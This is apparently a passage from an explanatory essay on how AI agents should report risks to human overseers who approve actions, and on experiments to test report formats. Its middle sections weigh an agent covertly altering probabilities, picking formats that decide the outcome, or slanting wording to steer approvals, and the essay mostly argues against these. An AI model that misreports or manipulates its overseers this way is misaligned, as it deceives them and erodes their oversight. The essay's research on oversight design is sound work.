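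*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, a preregistered experiment from November 2026, provides some evidence that inaccurate probabilities can help people. The 300 participants, all novices, judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed signs of cancer. They practised with predictions from an AI that was right about 94% of the time, then took a test without it. During practice, one group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, and a third saw only the AI's classifications.

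Only the first group's calibration improved. Its calibration error, a component of the Brier score, fell from 0.063 to 0.041. The novices had started overconfident, and the cautious probabilities seem to have lowered their confidence in general. They did not learn which cells were harder to judge.

This is evidence about teaching people to make their own judgments, since the test took place without the AI. The kind of inaccuracy that helps people learn may be the opposite of the kind that helps them decide. The paper cites an earlier study in which people decided more accurately with an AI's help when its probabilities were too extreme. Cautious probabilities would also overstate rare risks, because moving a small probability towards 50% makes it larger. For example, halving the log-odds of a 1% risk turns it into 9%, and the overseer would refuse a migration worth approving.

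The argument for corrective reports is that a report should help the overseer decide well. A developer who knows that an overseer refuses safe migrations after reading "1%" can predict that continuing to report 1% will lead to more of these refusals. Even the honest number influences the overseer because, as the November paper argues, an AI's probability is both a statement about the model and an intervention on the person who receives it.

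One argument for honesty is that a developer may mistake an overseer's values for a bias. An overseer who refuses at 1% might be overweighting the risk, or might have promised customers that their orders would never go missing. In the second case, correcting the reported probability would override the overseer's preference without their knowledge. An overseer who tracks outcomes will also find that migrations reported at 1.1% destroy records 4% of the time, and may start adjusting for the difference, so that the correction has the wrong effect. Finally, an auditor who compares reports with outcomes cannot easily tell a deliberate correction from a badly calibrated agent.

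When overseers are approving actions, the case for honesty seems stronger. How much a correction helps depends on knowing each overseer's bias, and the lottery experiments measured only an average over many people. An honest probability is useful to any overseer who knows their own threshold. The November paper also says its findings do not justify covert misreporting, and it recommends keeping the calibrated probability available and disclosing any altered signal.

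### Changing the format instead of the number

An agent could correct for bias without changing the 4% by choosing whether to present it as a percentage, a count, a chart or sampled outcomes. This might seem to avoid the conflict, because the agent would not have to state anything false.

However, a single format may not correct the bias for every risk. Suppose overseers overweight small risks they read about (γ = 0.7) and underweight those they see in samples (γ = 1.3). They would then refuse both the 1% and the 4% migration when the agent states the risk, and approve both when it shows samples, so either format leads to one mistake.

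The agent could get both decisions right by showing samples for the 1% risk and stating the 4% risk as a number. But then the choice of format would determine the decision, so the agent would in effect be recommending approval or refusal without saying so. An overseer who noticed the pattern could stop reading the outcomes and treat any set of samples as a sign to approve.

An open recommendation would serve the same purpose: "The risk is 4%, which is above your 2% threshold, so I recommend refusing." The overseer can check the reasoning, correct the threshold or disagree. This gives the overseer a way to notice the bias, though it doesn't remove it.

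Changing the format works better if the developer sets the rule in advance for all requests. Separate software could supply the probability and draw the outcomes, and proper and fair scores could keep both accurate. A reward based on overseers' decisions could then train only the explanation, such as whether to mention an unconfirmed address. The agent could still slant its wording, for example by writing "4%, but this is a routine change". Training would therefore need to include both migrations that overseers should approve and ones they should refuse, because an agent trained only on dangerous examples could earn the full reward by making every request sound alarming.

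## How to test which report leads to better oversight

A developer choosing a format for an agent's reports would need an experiment that gives some overseers stated probabilities and others sampled outcomes of the same risks. The experiment would also need to compare each format with ignoring the reports, because even the better format might hardly improve on that.

### The best scores with and without a report

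*The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) compares participants with an imaginary rational agent that takes part in the same experiment. This agent knows how the researchers generated the cases and always makes the decision with the best expected result. Its score without the charts or reports is the baseline, and its score with them is the benchmark. The difference is the value of the information, or the most that the reports can add.

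Suppose half of the migrations in an experiment have a 1% risk of destroying records and half have a 4% risk. Without reports, a rational overseer faces an average risk of 2.5%, which is above the 2% decision threshold, so they refuse everything and score 0. With accurate reports, they approve only the 1% migrations, gain half an hour on each, and average 0.25 hours per request, which is the value of the information.

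The method also divides any shortfall from the benchmark into two parts. Researchers calculate how well a rational agent would score if it saw only the participant's answers and knew which outcomes usually went with each answer. The gap between the benchmark and that score is belief loss, which comes from failing to tell the cases apart. The rest is optimization loss, which comes from failing to make good use of the distinctions the participant did make. The next table shows three overseers who refuse every migration and so score 0.

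| Estimate for 1% migrations | Estimate for 4% migrations | Score a rational agent could get from the estimates | Source of the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | 0 | Belief loss |
| 3% | 10% | 0.25 hours | Optimization loss |
| 1% | 4% | 0.25 hours | Optimization loss |

The names can mislead, because the overseer in the second row has wrong beliefs but the error counts as optimization loss. This overseer exaggerates so consistently that someone who knew the pattern could correct for it. All three overseers make identical decisions, so researchers need to ask for their risk estimates. They then have to compare those estimates with the true risks to distinguish the second overseer from the third, who reads the risks correctly and still refuses.

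Wu and colleagues applied their method to the sports game that Kale and colleagues had used to test charts. A rational player would average $1.57 million of game money per decision without looking at any charts, and $1.77 million by reading every chart perfectly. Participants' decisions earned more than the first amount and came fairly close to the second.

Their probability estimates seemed worse, since decisions based on them would have scored closer to the baseline. But a rational agent who knew what each estimate usually meant would have scored far better, so people had apparently learned a lot from the charts and had trouble expressing it as a probability. One possible reason is that the researchers asked how often the team would score more with the new player, whereas the decision depended on the chance of winning, which was also easier to read from the charts. An experiment with overseers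 should therefore ask for the chance that a migration will destroy records, since that determines whether to approve it.

A second reanalysis, by Wu and colleagues, weakens some of the evidence for quantile dotplots. In the bus experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, half of the decisions made with a 50-dot chart earned at least 95% of the best possible payoff. But someone who ignored the charts and always left at the best fixed time would have earned between 90% and 96%, depending on the scenario. In Wu and colleagues' analysis, short written forecasts led to the highest average payoffs, and the 50-dot chart came fourth, fourth and eighth in the three scenarios. However, they could not exactly reproduce the original payoffs, and they averaged over all trials, while the original ranking used only the last.

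The same problem could arise with migrations. If participants started each decision with 10 hours in their account, someone who refused everything would keep 10 of a possible 10.25 hours, or 98%. Instead of the share of total hours, researchers should report how much of the available 0.25 hours each format helps people gain. They should also pay participants enough for that gain to make reading the reports worth the effort. In the bus experiment, perfect use of the charts would have raised a participant's total pay by less than 10%.

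### What participants need to know

Approving a migration with a 4% risk of failure is a mistake if a failure would lose 49 hours. If it would lose only 9, the threshold would be 10%, and approving would be right. Participants who don't know how many hours a failure would lose have to guess, and the researchers can't tell whether they made a bad decision or just guessed a different number.

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) argues that researchers can attribute a poor decision to bias only if participants had enough information to work out the best one. Participants need to know which actions they can take, which outcomes are possible, and how the researchers will score each combination of action and outcome. They also need the probability of each outcome or enough information to calculate it.

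A statement that a migration has a 4% risk gives participants the probability directly. If they see 20 random outcomes instead, they also need to know how common different risks are to estimate the probability.

The paper examined 46 studies of people making decisions with AI help, published between 2018 and 2021. Of these, 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 gave participants, in at least one condition, enough information to identify the best decision. In 25 of the 39, researchers evaluated decisions by a different rule from the one they used to pay participants. If researchers pay people for every correct answer but judge them by hours saved, a participant who earns the most money may look irrational.

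Real overseers seldom get a scoring rule, so supplying one makes an experiment less realistic. Hullman and colleagues reply that leaving it out doesn't make participants act on the goals they would have in real life, because they have no real database to lose. An experiment without a clear rule can still show that one format leads to fewer approvals than another, but it can't show that the people who approved decided badly.

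### A proposed experiment

The following experiment would compare five formats. At a 4% risk, they would look like this:

| Format | What the overseer sees |
|---|---|
| Percentage | "4% chance of destroying records" |
| Natural frequency | "Of 1,000 migrations like this one, 40 destroy records" |
| 20 random outcomes | 20 short accounts, which include no failure 44% of the time |
| 20 quantiles | 19 accounts of success and 1 of failure |
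| Percentage plus examples | "4% chance of destroying records", with one account of success and one of failure |

Each participant would see one format throughout. They would start by handling either 5 or 50 requests that each had a 0.1% risk of failure, and would see the result of each approval. About 95% of people who approved all 50 would see no failure, so the researchers could create a long safe history without faking results. The researchers would separately analyse the few people who saw a failure.

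Participants would then decide on six more requests, without learning the results until the end. The requests would pair each failure rate (0.1%, 4% and 30%) with each loss (49 hours and 9 hours). A successful migration would always save 1 hour.

| Risk | Average result of approving if failure costs 49 hours | Average result of approving if failure costs 9 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +0.95 hours | +0.99 hours |
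| 4% | −1 hour | +0.6 hours |
| 30% | −14 hours | −2 hours |

Counting both the loss from approving an action that should be refused and the loss from refusing one that should be approved helps to show whether a format improves people's understanding of a risk or just alarms them. If a format makes people refuse a 4% risk whatever the stakes, it will prevent some wrong approvals but also cause some wrong refusals.

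The researchers would tell all participants what the two possible losses are, show them which one applies to each request, and tell them that the three risks are equally common in the last six requests. Participants who had seen 50 safe results and didn't know how common the risks were in the last six requests might reasonably expect another safe migration, and the researchers could mistake that expectation for complacency. The drawback is that announcing a new set of requests might itself make tired participants pay attention.

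Even a perfectly rational overseer would do worse with some formats. With a 49-hour loss, accurate percentages allow an average gain of 0.32 hours per request, but 20 random outcomes allow only 0.16. A rational overseer who sees 20 successes estimates the risk at 1.3% and approves, and so approves 44% of the migrations with a 4% risk. If participants do the same, their mistakes come from the small sample rather than from misreading it. With a 9-hour loss, random outcomes still allow 94% of the possible gain, because approving a migration with a 4% risk is then the right choice.

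The experiment favors quantiles more than real oversight would. Its three risks produce zero, one and six failures among 20 quantiles, so a participant who knows the possible risks can always identify the right one. In practice, an agent might also face a 2.4% risk, which would look the same as a 0.1% risk.

The researchers would measure the following:

- **Probability estimates:** After each decision, participants state the chance of failure and earn a bonus based on the Brier score, so that honest estimates pay best. Asking afterwards keeps the question from influencing that decision, though it may influence later ones.
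- **Unsafe and legitimate approval rates:** These are the shares of requests that participants approve among those they should refuse and those they should approve. Three of the six requests fall into each group.
- **Time:** If reading 20 accounts takes two minutes, it uses up about a fifth of the 10 minutes per request that random outcomes can save at the higher stakes.
- **Cost:** This is how far the participant's decisions fall short of the best possible result, in average hours.

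A report format that leads to fewer unsafe approvals can still waste more time. Suppose a failure wastes 49 hours. With format A, people approve 30% of requests with a 4% risk of failure and 2% of those with a 30% risk. With format B, they approve 20% and 5%. If there are equal numbers of requests at each risk, B has the lower unsafe approval rate, 12.5% compared with 16%. But for each pair of requests, one at each risk, unsafe approvals lose an average of 0.90 hours with B and 0.58 with A, because approving a 30% risk loses 14 times as much time on average as approving a 4% risk.

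Half of the last six requests are unsafe, which is far more than most overseers would see. Hossain and colleagues recommend varying this share in future studies and suggest testing whether people notice deliberately wrong summaries. In this experiment, some reports could give a 0.1% risk while the accompanying log showed that the agent had not confirmed the database address.

### How many people the experiment needs

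Small experiments can easily miss useful differences. Hossain and colleagues found unsafe approval rates of 24% (29 of 120) with the consequence statement and 33% (39 of 120) with the log. If these were the true rates and all decisions were independent, an experiment of that size would detect the difference only about 30% of the time.

The usual formula for comparing two proportions p₁ and p₂, whose average is p̄, gives the number of independent decisions needed in each condition:

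n = (1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For rates of 29/120 and 39/120, the experiment needs 458 decisions per condition. This falls to 394 if the rates are exactly 24% and 33%, so a small change in the assumed difference greatly changes the number of decisions needed.

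Repeated decisions by one person provide less information than the same number of decisions by different people, because a cautious person tends to refuse often and a trusting one tends to approve often. *The Saskatchewan rural health study* had a similar problem because members of a household resemble each other, and it adjusted for this by multiplying the result of the formula by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For overseers, m is the number of relevant decisions per person. The correlation ρ is 0 if one person's decisions are no more alike than those of different people, and 1 if each person always decides the same way.

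| Correlation between one person's decisions | People per condition, 6 decisions each | People per condition, 60 decisions each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 153 | 98 |
| 0.5 | 268 | 233 |

If decisions by the same person have a correlation of 0.2, asking each person for ten times as many decisions reduces the number of people needed by only about a third. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most correlations of this kind lie between 0 and 0.20, but it concerns groups such as seminar classes. Decisions by the same person may be more alike, so researchers would need a pilot study to estimate the correlation.

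In the proposed experiment, each person makes the most important decision, about a 4% risk with a 49-hour loss, only once. The five formats and two lengths of safe history make ten groups. If unsafe approval rates for this request differ by as much as in the example above, the total number of people depends on the question:

| Question | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Do two formats differ, averaging over short and long histories? | 229 | 2,290 |
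| Do two formats differ after a long history? | 458 | 4,580 |
| Does a long history change the difference between two formats by 8 points? | 916 | 9,160 |

These totals are for a single planned comparison. Five formats form ten pairs, and a standard correction for testing all ten raises the total from 458 people to 777. Researchers could recruit fewer people by choosing one or two comparisons in advance, such as percentages against random outcomes.

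The experiment could also be smaller if the format has a large effect. Lottery experiments found a gap of about 20 percentage points when people chose between a risky option and a safe one, though the gap may be smaller for a fixed list of outcomes. Detecting a difference that large, such as 30% versus 50%, takes only 93 independent decisions per condition. Researchers can explore likely effects in the *Multi-publication data set on experienced-based and description-based risky choice* (2018), which has open data from 28 publications.

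*Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) recommends simulation for designs too complex for a formula. Researchers would generate thousands of data sets with a known difference between formats and realistic variation between people, then count how often their planned analysis finds the difference.

### Language models as stand-in overseers

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* gives a reason for caution about using language models as overseers to avoid the expense of thousands of human participants. It tested 20 models and 360 people on three pairs of lotteries, once with gains and once with losses. One pair offered a 10% chance of 7 or a 20% chance of 4. The paper presented the lotteries either as stated probabilities or as a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. It calls the difference in choices between the two formats the description–history gap.

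The models fell into two groups. The leading reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, mostly chose the option with the higher expected payoff in both formats. Conversational models, such as GPT-4.1, did so less often and changed their choices much more when they saw a history. The order of the options also strongly influenced them. Neither group closely resembled the human participants. Across all the choices, the highest correlation between a leading model and people was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5.

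Seeing histories of outcomes instead of stated probabilities also moved people closer to the choices that maximise expected payoff, but it moved all the leading models further from them. A developer who chose a format by testing these models could therefore choose the wrong one. They might conclude from reasoning models that the format hardly matters, or from conversational models that probabilities are better when people would do better with samples.

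The evidence is limited because the study used only three pairs of lotteries, none with an outcome rarer than 10%, and newer models may behave differently. The researchers also asked the models to make their own choices, not predict a person's, so the results apply more directly to AI systems that review other agents' actions than to human overseers. Such a system might also respond differently to a percentage than to a list of outcomes.

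*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which models imitated the participants in 156 published experiments in psychology and management. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. A simulated experiment might therefore find that one format is better even if the formats work equally well. Running more simulations would make the false result look more certain.

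Researchers can correct for such errors by having a model predict real participants' answers. Suppose people approve 30% of unsafe requests, while the model predicts 20% for the same people and 22% for a much larger set of imagined people. The larger set seems slightly more inclined to approve, so the full correction raises the human estimate by 2 points to 32%. If the model predicts people poorly, the method uses a smaller correction.

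Predictions have so far only slightly reduced the number of people needed. Hullman and colleagues cite a study in which adding 100,000 predictions to 10,000 human decisions gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions. With the same improvement, a comparison that needs 458 people would still need about 406.

Models may be more useful before the experiment begins. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses simulated participants to improve drafts of experiments before people take part in them. Simulated overseers might reveal a confusing phrase in a report, for example, but people would still have to confirm that the new wording was clearer.

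Before relying on a model, a developer could also check whether it predicts people's choices in past lottery experiments. But the open data from the 28 publications have been online since 2018, so the model may have learned the results during training. A fairer test would use experiments published after the model's training data ended.
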